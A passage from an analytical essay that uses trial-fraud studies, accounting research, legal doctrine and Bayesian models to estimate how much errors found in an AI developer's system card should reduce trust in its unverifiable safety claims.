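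The closest thing to a visible error was a problem with registration. Researchers are supposed to register a trial's main outcome in advance, but in 11 of the 35 flawed trials (31%) they had either not registered one or reported a different one. The same was true of 32 of the other 174 trials (18%), a difference that could be due to chance. A standard checklist for the risk of bias did no better, since 34% of the fatally flawed trials received its worst rating, compared with 44% of those with milder problems.

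Both papers contain small errors that don't affect their conclusions. Carlisle counts 43 zombie trials in one place and 44 in another. Bramley and colleagues print "13/65" for a group that has only 35 trials, although the odds ratio beside it is correct for 35.

Visible anomalies reveal more when they accumulate across many papers by the same person. In 2012 Carlisle reported that the baseline figures in one researcher's trials, taken together, were highly unlikely to have come from proper random allocation. According to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*, the investigation that followed led to 172 retractions. A developer that publishes several system cards a year could eventually provide a similar body of evidence.

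Passing such a test proves less than failing it. Levayer and colleagues ran one on trials in spine journals, found no sign of fraud, and told readers they could generally assume the trials were genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues against drawing that conclusion. A lack of anomalies doesn't rule out fraud. Published figures can show that something is wrong, but only an investigation can establish whether the cause was fraud or honest error.

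### Reporting errors and withheld data

Psychologists usually report each result with a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. Readers can check most p-values by recalculating them from the numbers printed beside them, but they usually can't check the underlying data, which stay with the authors.

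Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011), in *Willingness to Share Research Data*, studied 49 papers whose authors Wicherts had asked for their data in 2005. Of the 1,148 significant results, 49 had a p-value that didn't match the other numbers reported with it. The 28 papers whose authors withheld the data had errors in 6.1% of their results, and the 21 papers whose authors shared it had errors in 2.3%. Seven papers reported a result as significant when the recalculated p-value was not, and none of their authors had shared data.

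In 47 of the 49 errors, the printed p-value was too small, which made the evidence look stronger. But Wicherts and colleagues examined only results reported as significant, so they couldn't have caught an error that made a significant result look insignificant.

A larger study did not confirm the link between errors and withheld data. In *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis on 286 papers published in 2012. They found errors with the program statcheck and removed its false alarms by hand. Papers with shared data had an estimated 17% fewer errors, but the confidence interval ran from 47% fewer to 31% more. Errors that changed whether a result was significant appeared in 14 of the 178 papers with withheld data (7.9%) and 7 of the 108 with shared data (6.5%).

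Researchers can often get the result they want by choosing how to analyze the data, so Claesen and colleagues also tried 96 reasonable versions of the main analysis, and only seven gave a statistically significant link. Nuijten, Borghuis and colleagues, including Wicherts, had already run three larger studies, reported in *Journal Data Sharing Policies and Statistical Reporting Inconsistencies in Psychology*. The studies found no convincing link between errors and whether a paper's data were available, although one journal that required open data had fewer errors than one that only recommended it.

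Even a strong link between reporting errors and withheld data would have been hard to interpret, because honest researchers also withhold data. Of the 28 authors who didn't share with Wicherts, 12 had promised to send the data later, often saying that they needed to write a guide to it first. Withholding data makes a claim hard to check, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. A more informative test would be to repeat the experiments and see whether results from papers with reporting errors failed to replicate more often, though a sound result can also fail by chance.

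### Small errors in company accounts

If an old accounting error is material, meaning it would matter to investors, the company has to withdraw the old accounts and issue a restatement. If it isn't, the company can quietly revise the old figures the next time it publishes them, or put the correction into the current year's accounts as an "out-of-period adjustment".

*Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2021) found that companies that corrected supposedly immaterial errors were more likely to have material errors later, to disclose weaknesses in their internal controls, and to receive letters about their accounts from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Eller College of Management (2021) quotes Choudhary as calling immaterial errors "an equal or better indicator" of potential problems than errors serious enough for a restatement.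 Audit Analytics' *Literature Review* describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study, based on 2,385 immaterial errors from 2008 to 2014. Revisions were a stronger warning sign than out-of-period adjustments.

The result is less clear than it looks because managers and their auditors decide which errors are immaterial. Over the period Audit Analytics describes, the frequency of immaterial errors rose from 4% to 9%, while that of material errors fell from 3.2% to 1.5%. Virginia Tech's *Andrew Acito Quoted in Wall Street Journal* reports that formal restatements had fallen by more than 80% since 2005, and that some companies seemed to ignore the usual guideline that an error of 5% of earnings is material. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (2019) raises the same suspicion. If some large errors were labeled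 immaterial, the study partly shows that serious errors predict other serious errors. AI developers can similarly understate an error by calling its correction a clarification.

Auditors and regulators may also examine a company more closely after it admits a mistake. As with Carlisle's spreadsheets, they would then find more faults even if the company had no more than its competitors.

Beyer, Draeger and Rapley (2020), in *Audit Engagement Review*, checked 1,875 audit reports for errors that were trivial in themselves: wrong dates, misspellings and missing standard wording. Auditors publish these short reports with a company's accounts, and several people on the audit team review them. The researchers reasoned that a team that missed such errors might also have done a poor job of reviewing the rest of the audit, which outsiders can't see.

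Errors in audit reports predicted minor misstatements but not serious ones. Companies whose reports contained errors later made more out-of-period adjustments, but they did not have more revisions or restatements. The lack of a link to serious misstatements may only reflect the sample size. If companies restate about 1.5% of the time, 1,875 audits would lead to only about 28 restatements, too few to reveal a modest link.

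Two further results suggest why visible errors might predict hidden ones. Audit reports contained more errors when auditors finished close to the filing deadline, which is consistent with haste causing both misspellings and missed misstatements. Partners whose reports contained more errors also had more later adjustments at their other clients. This is good evidence for a shared cause, because those adjustments were in accounts outside the original sample. AI developers also write system cards to meet a launch date, so a rushed card may well have followed rushed testing.

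### How large the likelihood ratio is

Three of the studies give enough detail to calculate likelihood ratios. The ratios in the table apply to the odds of the hidden problem.

| Study | Visible sign | Hidden problem | Ratio if the sign is present | Ratio if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues | Any discrepancy | Retraction | 1.75 | 0.31 |
| Cole and colleagues | Three or more discrepancies | Retraction | 2.1 | 0.45 |
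| Bramley and colleagues | Main outcome unregistered or changed | Fatally flawed trial | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| Claesen and colleagues | Error that changes significance | Withheld data | 1.2 | 0.99 |

The ratios of 1.7 and 1.2 are both compatible with no link. Together, the studies suggest that an ordinary visible error multiplies the odds of a hidden problem by between 1 and 2.5. Cole's 1.75 is a reasonable central figure for trials because that study had the best design, but the null results from psychology are a reason to choose a lower one.

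A reader who starts from the odds that a document is sound uses the inverse of the same ratios. Finding an error multiplies those odds by 48/84, or 0.57, and a thorough search that finds none multiplies them by 52/16, or 3.25.

These figures describe whole documents, and an unsound document can still contain many true claims. Suppose that 20% of documents are unsound, and that a particular kind of claim is false in half of the unsound documents and in 5% of the sound ones. With Cole's percentages, a reader would find a visible error in about 74% of the documents where the claim is false and 52% of those where it is true, so the likelihood ratio for the claim is only about 1.4. The ratio for a claim is always closer to 1 than the ratio for the document, unless every claim of that kind is false in unsound documents and true in sound ones.

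### From trials and accounts to system cards

None of these ratios comes from AI safety documents, and there are several reasons to expect different ones.

The most obvious difference between system cards and the reports Cole studied is that system cards are much longer. About half of Cole's unretracted reports had no discrepancy, but Bianchi's checker flagged mistakes in nearly all the AI papers it read. If 99% of sound cards and 100% of unsound ones contain an error, finding one barely raises the odds that a card is unsound (a likelihood ratio of 1.01). The reader would have to compare the card's errors per claim with those of other cards. Wicherts made that kind of comparison, but Claesen couldn't replicate the result.

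An error should lower trust most in claims from the same team or reviewer, although outsiders seldom know who was responsible for which claims. The results for partners in Beyer's study suggest that carelessness carries over when the same person is responsible for both pieces of work. The people who write up a small trial have often collected the data themselves, but a system card combines the work of many teams, so a mislabeled chart may be the fault of a designer who had nothing to do with the biology tests.

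The hidden faults in these studies, false patient data and misstated accounts, are both errors about facts that someone had on record. The studies are therefore most relevant to claims that a person with inside access could check, such as whether staff reviewed every safety incident. They are of very little use in judging whether a model has hidden aims.

Finally, writing tools have changed since Cole's retracted reports appeared between 1983 and 2012, when authors had to catch their own contradictions. A developer can now use an AI checker to remove most of the wrong totals from a draft in an afternoon, without fixing any faults in the underlying tests. A card without visible errors would then be weaker evidence of soundness than an error-free trial report was. An obvious error might be stronger evidence of carelessness, because it suggests that nobody ran the checker.

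The calculated ratio of 1.4 is a sensible starting point for a claim that someone inside the company could test, but the ratio should be close to 1 for a judgement that nobody can test. A ratio well above 2 needs a specific reason, such as evidence that the error was deliberate or that the same faulty script produced both the checked and unchecked numbers.

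## Calculating how far to trust the claims that cannot be checked

The checker found 3 errors among 60 claims in the invented card. The reader now wants to know what those errors mean for the 240 claims the public can't test, such as the statement that staff reviewed every safety incident before release.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem for well over a century, because witnesses often say some things that other evidence can contradict and others that only they could know. When a court catches a witness in a falsehood, three responses have serious defenders: rejecting all the testimony, judging each statement separately, or asking what caused the falsehood and whether the same cause affected the rest.

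### False in one thing, false in everything

The Latin maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* means "false in one thing, false in everything". It began as a strict rule that jurors had to disregard any witness they found had lied under oath. Harris, an American appeals judge, explains in an opinion on an attempted theft that the rule arose because the common law barred convicted felons from testifying, and perjury was a felony.

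Modern American courts usually make the rule optional. Just Security's *Credibility of Witnesses* (2024) reproduces a jury instruction proposed for a criminal trial in New York. Under it, jurors who find that a witness intentionally testified falsely about a material fact "may disregard that witness's entire testimony" or reject only the untruthful part. They may also consider whether inconsistencies concern important facts or are minor ones to be expected when several people describe the same event.

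A good modern defense of the maxim comes from a federal appeals judge, Bea (2013), in *Li v. Holder*. Enying Li had asked for asylum in the United States. She said that Chinese authorities had forced her to have an abortion, and that police had arrested and beaten her for belonging to an unofficial church. An immigration judge found contradictions in her account of the church. For example, she said she hadn't been baptized because new members had to wait six to twelve months, but she said she had attended for nineteen months. The immigration judge rejected both claims, and Bea upheld the decision.

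Bea conceded that the contradictions had nothing to do with the abortion. But the same person had testified about both events, and Li offered no other evidence for either. Bea also argued that if applicants lost only the claim that contained a lie, they would have an incentive to make as many claims as possible and hope that one escaped contradiction.

The argument from incentives applies well to AI developers. If readers who caught a false claim rejected only that claim, a developer would lose little by filling its system card with flattering statements that outsiders could not test. The argument that the same person made both claims is weaker, since many people write each card.

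Bea limited the maxim to willful falsehoods about material facts and said that it doesn't cover innocent mistakes, which would exclude most errors in system cards. The limit can also be hard to respect. Bea himself treated Li's contradictions as grounds for using the maxim, although the findings he quotes are only that the contradictions cast doubt on her credibility, not that she lied on purpose.

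Without that limit, the maxim would be useless for long documents. AI checkers find mistakes in nearly all technical papers, so a reader who rejected every document with an error would reject nearly all of those papers.

Another federal appeals judge, Posner (2007), called the maxim discredited in *Kadia, Henry A. v. Mukasey, Michael*, citing the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who had dismissed it as "primitive psychology". Posner wrote that anyone who has tried a case knows that witnesses fumble, misspeak and exaggerate, and that few trials would reach a judgment if every slip discredited a witness completely.

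Henry Kadia, who had also applied for asylum, said that the government of Cameroon had repeatedly arrested and tortured him. The immigration judge concluded that his story was either exaggerated or completely untrue, and thought it didn't matter which. Posner thought the difference was vital, because if the police had arrested Kadia three times instead of six, he might still have good reason to fear going home. Similarly, a developer that exaggerates how often its model refuses dangerous requests may still have a model that is safe enough to release.

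### Judging each claim separately

Judge Morgan Christen dissented from Bea's opinion. She argued that Li was entitled to a decision on the abortion claim whether or not anyone believed her about the church, because Li's baptism and passport had no bearing on what had happened in the hospital. Christen quoted another appeals court that had refused to let one finding of unreliability "beget another" and had required a specific reason for each one.

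Christen also pointed out that asylum seekers have unusual trouble proving their claims. They often flee without documents and then wait a long time for a hearing, so errors and missing evidence are common even among honest applicants. AI developers have a much better opportunity to keep records, so they have less excuse for such problems.

Judging claims separately works well when each has its own evidence. If an outside laboratory has repeated a biology test and published the data, a wrong citation elsewhere in the card doesn't affect the result. Even Bea agreed that a court shouldn't use the maxim against a claim that rests on a provable fact, such as that an applicant has two children. Another court, in a decision both judges discussed, held that a single false document may undermine an applicant's uncorroborated evidence, but that a judge must still consider the corroborated evidence.

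But for many unverifiable claims, including the statement about incident reviews, the only evidence a reader can see is that the developer made them. Judging such a claim "on its own merits" therefore means judging how reliable the developer is, and the errors elsewhere in the card are evidence about that. Ignoring those errors amounts to assuming a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

### Errors as signs of a shared cause

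The remaining approach is to ask what caused the error and whether that cause also affected the untested claims. Posner came close to this when he distinguished innocent mistakes from slips showing that a witness "is a liar or his memory completely unreliable". A misremembered date is little reason to doubt the rest of the testimony unless the witness's memory fails constantly, which would affect all of it.

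This approach keeps the most persuasive parts of the other two. It treats a proven lie as a reason to doubt every claim the liar had a motive to falsify, and a designer's misprint as a reason to doubt hardly any. But it is harder to apply, because outsiders seldom know what caused an error. In Posner's case, the immigration judge noticed that Kadia's written statement and a supporting affidavit from a human rights group both misspelled "diehard" as "die heart", and suspected that Kadia had forged the affidavit. Posner found that "die heart" is a common variant in Cameroon, so the cause the two errors shared was the local form of English.

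A reader's assumptions about the cause can also lead them to dismiss evidence that those assumptions are wrong. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) defines its title term as a failure to learn from new evidence because of what one already believes about its source. It accepts that dismissing evidence from an unreliable source can be reasonable, but only if the judgement that the source is unreliable was itself reasonable. As a remedy, it proposes a second level of assessment, in which the reader tests that judgement by looking at how consistent the source is, how well its predictions turn out and how far other sources agree with it. Someone who has decided that a developer is dishonest should therefore be able to say what would change their mind.

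### Doubts about management in ISA 580

Company auditors have formal rules for extending doubt from one statement to others. Some facts are hard to establish without asking a company's managers, so auditors require them to sign "written representations". Managers state, for example, that they have given the auditor all the relevant information and recorded every transaction. The assurance checklist that METR put to OpenAI about GPT-5 served a similar purpose.

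Paragraphs 16 to 20 of ISA 580, the international standard on these statements, cover what to do when the auditor doubts them. Under paragraph 16, an auditor with concerns about management's competence, integrity, ethical values or diligence must determine how those concerns affect the reliability of management's statements, oral or written, and of the audit evidence in general. Sloppy work, even without dishonesty, is enough to make an auditor reconsider statements on other subjects.

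Under paragraph 17, an auditor who finds that a written representation conflicts with other evidence must first try to resolve the conflict. Only if that fails must the auditor reconsider the assessment of management and then decide what this means for everything else management has said.

If the auditor concludes that the representations are unreliable, paragraph 18 requires appropriate action, including considering whether to change the audit opinion. If managers refuse to sign, paragraph 19 requires the auditor to discuss the refusal with them, reassess their integrity and consider how the refusal affects the other evidence.

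Under paragraph 20, the auditor must disclaim an opinion, which means declining to say whether the accounts are sound, if management won't sign the basic statements about preparing the accounts, disclosing information and recording transactions. The auditor must also do so if doubts about management's integrity are serious enough to make those statements unreliable. Doubts about competence alone don't trigger this paragraph. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* explains that a disclaimer is required because the auditor can't judge from other evidence alone whether management has met these responsibilities.

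An auditor issues a disclaimer when there isn't enough trustworthy evidence to decide whether the accounts are accurate, so a disclaimer doesn't mean that they are false. A reader who stops trusting a developer is in much the same position on its unverifiable claims.

Auditors are also stricter than most readers of system cards about what counts as enough evidence. ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, says in its guide to the standard that written representations support other evidence but are never sufficient alone. By that rule, an auditor couldn't accept the statement about incident reviews just because an honest and careful developer had made it.

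ISA 580 requires auditors to determine the effect of their doubts, but its paragraphs on doubt contain no method for calculating that effect. Philosophers and psychologists have built models that calculate it.

### What remains when a source is unreliable

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann developed a simple model of testimony. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes it and compares it with a rival model. Its three variables are whether a claim is true, whether the source is reliable, and what the source reports. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one reports as if it had flipped a coin, regardless of whether the claim is true.

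Call the reader's probability for the claim before hearing the report *h*, and the probability that the source is reliable *r*. If the source then reports that the claim is true, Bayes' rule gives:

probability that the claim is true = *h* × (*r* + ½(1 − *r*)) ÷ (*h* × *r* + ½(1 − *r*))

Suppose that before reading a developer's claim that staff reviewed every incident, a reader thinks it is 60% likely to be true. If the reader thinks the developer is 80% likely to be reliable, reading the claim raises its probability to 93%. If the reader thinks the developer is only 50% likely to be reliable, the probability rises to 82%. If the reader is certain the developer is unreliable, it stays at 60%.

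A real developer that was unreliable would probably say it had reviewed every incident whether or not it had, rather than flip a coin. Changing both 1/2s in the formula to 1 allows for this, and the three results become 88%, 75% and 60%. The last figure doesn't change, because a source that would make the same claim in any case provides no information.

Discovering that a source is unreliable therefore takes the reader back to the prior, the probability they would have given the claim without the source's word. It doesn't prove the claim false. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, an early paper on the model, gives the same result for sources that report at random. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019) applies similar reasoning to trials, where testimony from a discredited source should have little or no effect on belief.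 It also notes that evidence about a source's credibility generally doesn't settle how credible the source is.

This makes the prior very important. A reader who stops trusting a developer should still believe that its staff held meetings, because nearly all companies do, but should doubt an unsupported claim that it has eliminated deception in its models, because that would be surprising from any developer.

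The reader can also use the model to judge a source by how plausible its claims are. If the reader starts with an 80% chance that the source is reliable and hears a claim that seemed 60% likely, the chance of reliability rises to about 83%. If the claim seemed only 20% likely, the chance of reliability falls to about 62%. A surprising claim can therefore lower trust in the source before anyone has shown the claim to be false.

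The rival model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, allows for "anti-reliable" sources, which tend to say the opposite of the truth. Hearing such a source make a claim is a reason to believe the claim less. Collins and colleagues tested whether people treat sources this way. They asked participants to rate how convincing various claims were from 0 to 10, then rate them again after learning who had made them. Some claims were about cough remedies, and the speaker was either a specialist nurse or a drug addict.

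In the first experiment, with 99 participants, a reliable source raised the ratings by an average of 1.8 points and an unreliable source lowered them by 0.7. In a repeat with 79 participants, a reliable source raised them by 2.2 and an unreliable source lowered them by 1.7. People therefore seemed to treat the unreliable sources as evidence against the claims. Part of the fall may have a simpler explanation, though. Participants first saw each claim without a speaker, and may have imagined an ordinary person saying it. Learning that the speaker was unreliable would then remove some trust they had already given.

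Expected claims also made their sources seem more reliable in both experiments. Unexpected claims clearly made sources seem less reliable in the first experiment, but the repeat was inconclusive on this point. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model of how people revise their view of a source.

A reader of system cards should be wary of treating a developer as anti-reliable, meaning more likely to make a claim when it is false than when it is true. A company with a serious security problem might boast more about its security, but a company with good security also has reason to boast. Ordinary exaggeration makes a claim weaker evidence without making it evidence of the opposite.

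### Three types of author

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source never makes a mistake. If a single level of reliability covered a whole system card, one misprinted score would prove the source unreliable, and the probability of every other claim would return to its prior. This rule is nearly as harsh as the legal maxim, and it makes no sense for long documents, in which even careful authors make mistakes.

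A more realistic calculation allows for several types of author, each with its own error rates. For the invented card, the reader considers three types. Careful authors make few errors of any kind. Slip-prone authors make many small mistakes but describe their work honestly. Slanted authors copy numbers fairly accurately but bias their claims in the developer's favor, whether or not they mean to deceive.

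| Author type | Starting probability | Errors found among checkable claims | False claims among unverifiable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 1% | 5% |
| Slip-prone | 40% | 6% | 8% |
| Slanted | 10% | 2% | 40% |

All of these inputs are invented. The error rates in the third column are those a checker would find, so they already allow for errors the checker misses. The 40% for slanted authors assumes that a claim is no more likely to be true because they made it, which matches the earlier example, where a claim was 60% likely to be true before anyone made it.

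Before the spot check, the reader should expect 9.7% of the unverifiable claims to be false:

0.50 × 5% + 0.40 × 8% + 0.10 × 40% = 9.7%

The checker then finds 3 errors in 60 claims. For an author type with error rate *p*, the chance of this result is 34,220 × *p*³ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁷, where 34,220 is the number of ways to choose 3 claims from 60. The chance is 1.9% for a careful author, 21.7% for a slip-prone one and 8.7% for a slanted one.

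Multiplying each chance by the type's starting probability gives 0.96%, 8.69% and 0.87%, which add up to 10.52%. Dividing each of the three by that total gives the new probabilities of the types: about 9% careful, 83% slip-prone and 8% slanted. The expected share of false unverifiable claims is then:

0.092 × 5% + 0.826 × 8% + 0.082 × 40% ≈ 10.4%

The three errors have greatly changed the reader's view of the authors, who are probably slip-prone. But the errors have raised the expected share of false claims only from 9.7% to 10.4%, because slip-prone authors are nearly as truthful as careful ones about matters nobody can check. That rise implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, a little below the 1.4 that the studies of medical trials suggested.

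The direction of the errors is more informative, because all three on the invented card favored the developer. This calculation assumes that each error has a 50% chance of favoring the developer if the author is careful or slip-prone, and a 90% chance if the author is slanted. The chance that all three favor the developer is then 12.5% for careful and slip-prone authors, as in the sign test, and 0.9³, or 72.9%, for slanted authors. Including this evidence raises the probability that the authors are slanted to 34% and the expected share of false claims to 18.8%.

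| Result of the spot check | Careful | Slip-prone | Slanted | Unverifiable claims expected to be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet done | 50% | 40% | 10% | 9.7% |
| No errors | 87% | 3% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Three errors, direction unknown | 9% | 83% | 8% | 10.4% |
| Three errors, all favoring the developer | 7% | 59% | 34% | 18.8% |

Three errors were too few for the sign test, but in this calculation their direction matters far more than their number. If one of the three had made the developer look worse, the expected share of false claims would have been about 9.5%, slightly lower than before the check.

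Finding no errors in the checked claims is only mildly reassuring. It nearly rules out slip-prone authors, but it hardly changes the probability that the authors are slanted, because slanted authors make few visible errors. Slanted authors account for almost half of the false claims that the reader still expects.

The average of 18.8% can also mislead. It implies about 26 false claims among the card's 140 that someone with inside access could test, but none of the three types of author is likely to produce that number. A careful author would produce about 7, a slip-prone one about 11 and a slanted one about 56. The average is high because there is a one-in-three chance that the card is very misleading.

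The two rival approaches are special cases of this calculation. Judging each claim separately is right if all three types of author make false unverifiable claims equally often, since knowing the type would then not change the estimate. The legal maxim, taken literally, is right if one type of author makes only false claims and the error proves that the authors are of that type. With the inputs used here, 60% of the authors' unverifiable claims would be true even if the authors were proven to be slanted.

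### Changing the inputs

The inputs are invented, so the table below shows how much the answer depends on them. Each row after the first changes one assumption. When the probability of slanted authors changes, careful and slip-prone authors still split the remaining probability 5 to 4.

| Assumption | Before the check | No errors | Three errors | Three errors, all favoring the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
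| Original inputs | 9.7% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 18.8% |
| 2% of authors are slanted | 7.0% | 5.8% | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| 30% of authors are slanted | 16.4% | 15.2% | 16.0% | 29.3% |
| 15% of slanted authors' unverifiable claims are false | 7.2% | 6.0% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| Checkers find errors in 6% of slanted authors' checkable claims | 9.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 26.0% |
| Checkers find errors in 0.5% of slanted authors' checkable claims | 9.7% | 12.3% | 7.8% | 8.3% |

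After three favorable errors, the expected share of false claims ranges from about 8% to 29%, depending on how suspicious the reader was to begin with. A reader who thought 2% of developers are slanted should now see a 10.5% chance that this one is, still well below the 30% where a more suspicious reader started. Both have seen the same errors and reasoned the same way, so checking the card together won't settle their disagreement. They would have to discuss why they started with such different views of developers.

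The last two rows show how the result depends on the link between slant and carelessness. If slanted authors make as many visible errors as slip-prone ones, a clean check is quite reassuring and errors are alarming. But if slanted authors proofread the checkable claims better than anyone else, a clean check should make the reader more suspicious, and a few errors should be slightly reassuring. Nobody has measured this link for AI developers, so the reader can't be sure that an error is a reason to trust a document less.

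Lowering the chance that a slanted author's error is favorable from 90% to 70% has a smaller effect. It reduces the expected share of false claims after three favorable errors from 18.8% to 14.1%.

The inputs should also depend on the kind of claim. The original inputs suit claims about facts on record inside the company. For the 100 claims that nobody can test, such as the claim that the model has no hidden aims, careful authors may be wrong almost as often as slanted ones because the subject is so difficult. Suppose 20% of such claims are false when the authors are careful or slip-prone, and 30% when they are slanted. The reader should then expect 21% to be false before the check and about 23% after finding three favorable errors. These claims deserve less trust from the start, and finding the errors lowers that trust only slightly.

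### A safety case that needs four claims

A safety case often fails if any one of several claims is false. Suppose the invented developer's safety case depends on four claims that only insiders can test. The reader needs the probability that all four are true, and the types of author affect this probability more than they affect the probability that a single claim is true.

The calculation assumes that, once the reader knows the type of author, each claim is true or false independently of the others. A careful author's claims are each 95% likely to be true, so the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or 81%. For a slip-prone author it is 0.92⁴, or 72%, and for a slanted one it is 0.60⁴, or 13%. Weighting these figures by the starting probabilities of the types gives:

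0.50 × 81% + 0.40 × 72% + 0.10 × 13% ≈ 71%

For a reader who was fairly confident in the safety case, three errors in the developer's favor change the weights to 7%, 59% and 34% and lower the chance that all four unverifiable claims hold to 52%. The errors might have been as minor as a score two points too high.

These figures also partly support the legal maxim. If the checker proved that the authors were slanted, each of the four claims would still be more likely true than false, but the chance that all four were true would be only 13%. The checker would be wrong to conclude that any particular claim was false, but could reasonably reject the safety case.

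The chance that four unverifiable claims are all true is 71% before the check and 52% after the three favorable errors. Raising the average chance for a single claim to the fourth power underestimates both figures. That average is 90.3% before the check and 81.2% after the errors, which gives 0.903⁴ = 66% and 0.812⁴ = 43%.

The shortcut fails because it uses 81.2% for every claim, even though the same authors made all four. If the first claim turned out to be true, the authors would be less likely to be slanted, so the second claim would be more likely to be true. After the three favorable errors, the first claim has an 81.2% chance of being true. The second has an 84.1% chance if the first is true, the third has an 86.5% chance if the first two are true, and the fourth has an 88.3% chance if the first three are true. Multiplying these four figures gives the correct 52%.

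A reader can calculate limits without assuming anything about how the claims are connected. The chance that all four are true is at most the chance of the least likely one, which is 81%, and at least 100% minus the sum of their chances of being false, or 100% − 4 × 18.8% ≈ 25%. This range is too wide to support many decisions, so the reader has to consider what the claims have in common.

### The difficulty of putting numbers on confidence

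Barrett and colleagues ran into similar problems when they tried to calculate confidence in a safety case about cyberattacks. One claim in the case was that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It rested on three narrower claims: that monitoring would detect the attack within a day, that staff would update the safety case within five more days, and that they would then shut the model down within one day.

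Barrett's team assigned seven made-up probabilities, each between 60% and 90%, to these claims and the assumptions connecting them. Multiplying the probabilities gave only about 17%. The team also tried the "sum of doubts" method, which subtracts every separate doubt from 100%, as in the lower limit above. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the result was zero.

Multiplication assumes that the claims are independent, and Barrett and colleagues admit that they often aren't. For example, the same budget and people might support both the monitoring and the shutdown. Barrett and colleagues say that adding up the doubts also assumes independence, but the sum gives a lower limit on the confidence that all the claims are true, and that limit holds even if the claims are dependent.

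Both methods also penalize thoroughness. Each additional uncertain claim lowers the total, so a developer that spells out ten assumptions gets a lower score than one that leaves the same ten implicit in three vague sentences. The framework Barrett's team used lets assessors adjust the results by hand to compensate, but these adjustments are subjective and make the results harder to reproduce.

The probabilities are an even bigger difficulty. Many claims about advanced AI have no record of past cases to count, and any data that exist may not apply to a new model used in new conditions, so experts have to rely on judgement. Barrett's team had several language models play the experts and produce estimates through a structured procedure, hoping to make the estimates more transparent and easier to reproduce. It might, but reproducible estimates can still be wrong, for example because the models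 share a bias.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that such numbers are more useful for comparisons and "what if" questions than as absolute measures of confidence. The same applies to the numbers for the three types of author. In every row of the table of assumptions, three errors that all favor the developer give more reason to distrust its unverifiable claims than three errors whose direction is unknown. That comparison is more reliable than any of the percentages, such as the estimate that 18.8% of a developer's unverifiable claims are false.

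The team also suggests supporting an important claim with several different arguments, so that it still has support if one fails. This helps less if the same authors supply all the arguments. Suppose a claim has four supporting arguments, each resting on its own unverifiable statement, and only one of the statements needs to be true. After the three favorable errors, a reader who treated the statements as independent would put the chance that all four were false at about 0.1%. Allowing for the types of author raises that chance to about 0.9%, roughly seven times as high, because slanted authors could have slanted all four. An argument from someone outside the company would protect the claim better than another from the same authors.

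## When the authors know what will be checked

The calculation with three types of author treated each type's error rate as fixed. In practice, most authors will take more care over the claims they expect readers to check.

Suppose a careful developer gets 1% of its checkable claims wrong and a careless one gets 6% wrong. A random sample of 60 claims would contain no errors about 55% of the time for the careful developer and 2.4% of the time for the careless one. The careful developer is therefore about 22 times as likely to produce a clean sample. But if the careless developer knows that readers check scores and citations, it can run an AI checker over them before publication and bring its error rate down to 1%, without making its statement about incident reviews any more reliable. Both developers are then equally likely to produce a clean sample, so a clean sample no longer helps readers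 tell them apart.

Checkable claims can end up more accurate than the rest of a document without any dishonesty, because proofreaders have limited time and spend it where mistakes would be most embarrassing. A dishonest author has an even stronger reason to get the small facts right. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper about AI agents that misstate how confident they are, treats a source's honesty and ability as separate traits. Accurate citations are evidence of ability, but an able and dishonest author would get them right too.

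### Earning trust with small claims and spending it on a large one

*A Theory of Credibility*, by the economist Joel Sobel (1985), models an audience deciding whether to trust a source whose motives are unclear. A friendly source wants the audience to decide well and always tells the truth. A hostile source wants it to decide badly, but can pass for a friendly one by being accurate. The audience learns after each claim whether it was true, so a single lie permanently exposes the source. The hostile source's best strategy is therefore to tell the truth while little is at stake and lie when a lie is worth more than its reputation.

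In a simplified example, two developers each make two claims. One developer always tells the truth, and the other is an opportunist that does whatever pays best. Each first publishes a benchmark score. Inflating the score would bring in $1 million of extra sales, but readers would rerun the test and catch the lie. Each then states that its staff reviewed every safety incident. The opportunist's statement is false, but it would bring in $10 million if readers believed it, and they can't test it until they have paid.

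| The opportunist's choice | Gain from the score | Gain from the safety claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflate the score | $1 million | Nothing, because nobody believes it | $1 million |
| Report the score accurately | Nothing extra | $10 million | $10 million |

The opportunist therefore publishes an accurate score. Suppose a reader starts out 80% confident that the developer is honest. Both types would publish an accurate score, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 80%. A reader who wrongly assumed that opportunists inflate half their scores would move to 89% and trust the false safety claim more because the score was accurate.

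The result depends on how much the second claim is worth. If it would bring the opportunist only $500,000, the opportunist would earn more by inflating the score and taking the $1 million, so an accurate score would prove that the developer was honest. Accuracy about small things is good evidence of honesty when the source has nothing larger to gain later, but a company launching a major product probably has something larger to gain.

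Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, give a longer example, based on a related model, in which a board fills a post for each of five terms. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that an able candidate shares its preferences. A candidate who secretly disagrees still follows the board's policy for the first three terms, is equally likely to follow it or his own in the fourth, and follows his own in the fifth. Both kinds of candidate behave identically for the first three terms, so three good terms leave the board's estimate at one in three. A good fourth term raises it only to one in two. The board still benefits from hiring an able candidate, because it gets at least three good terms, which it values more than what the safe alternative would deliver.

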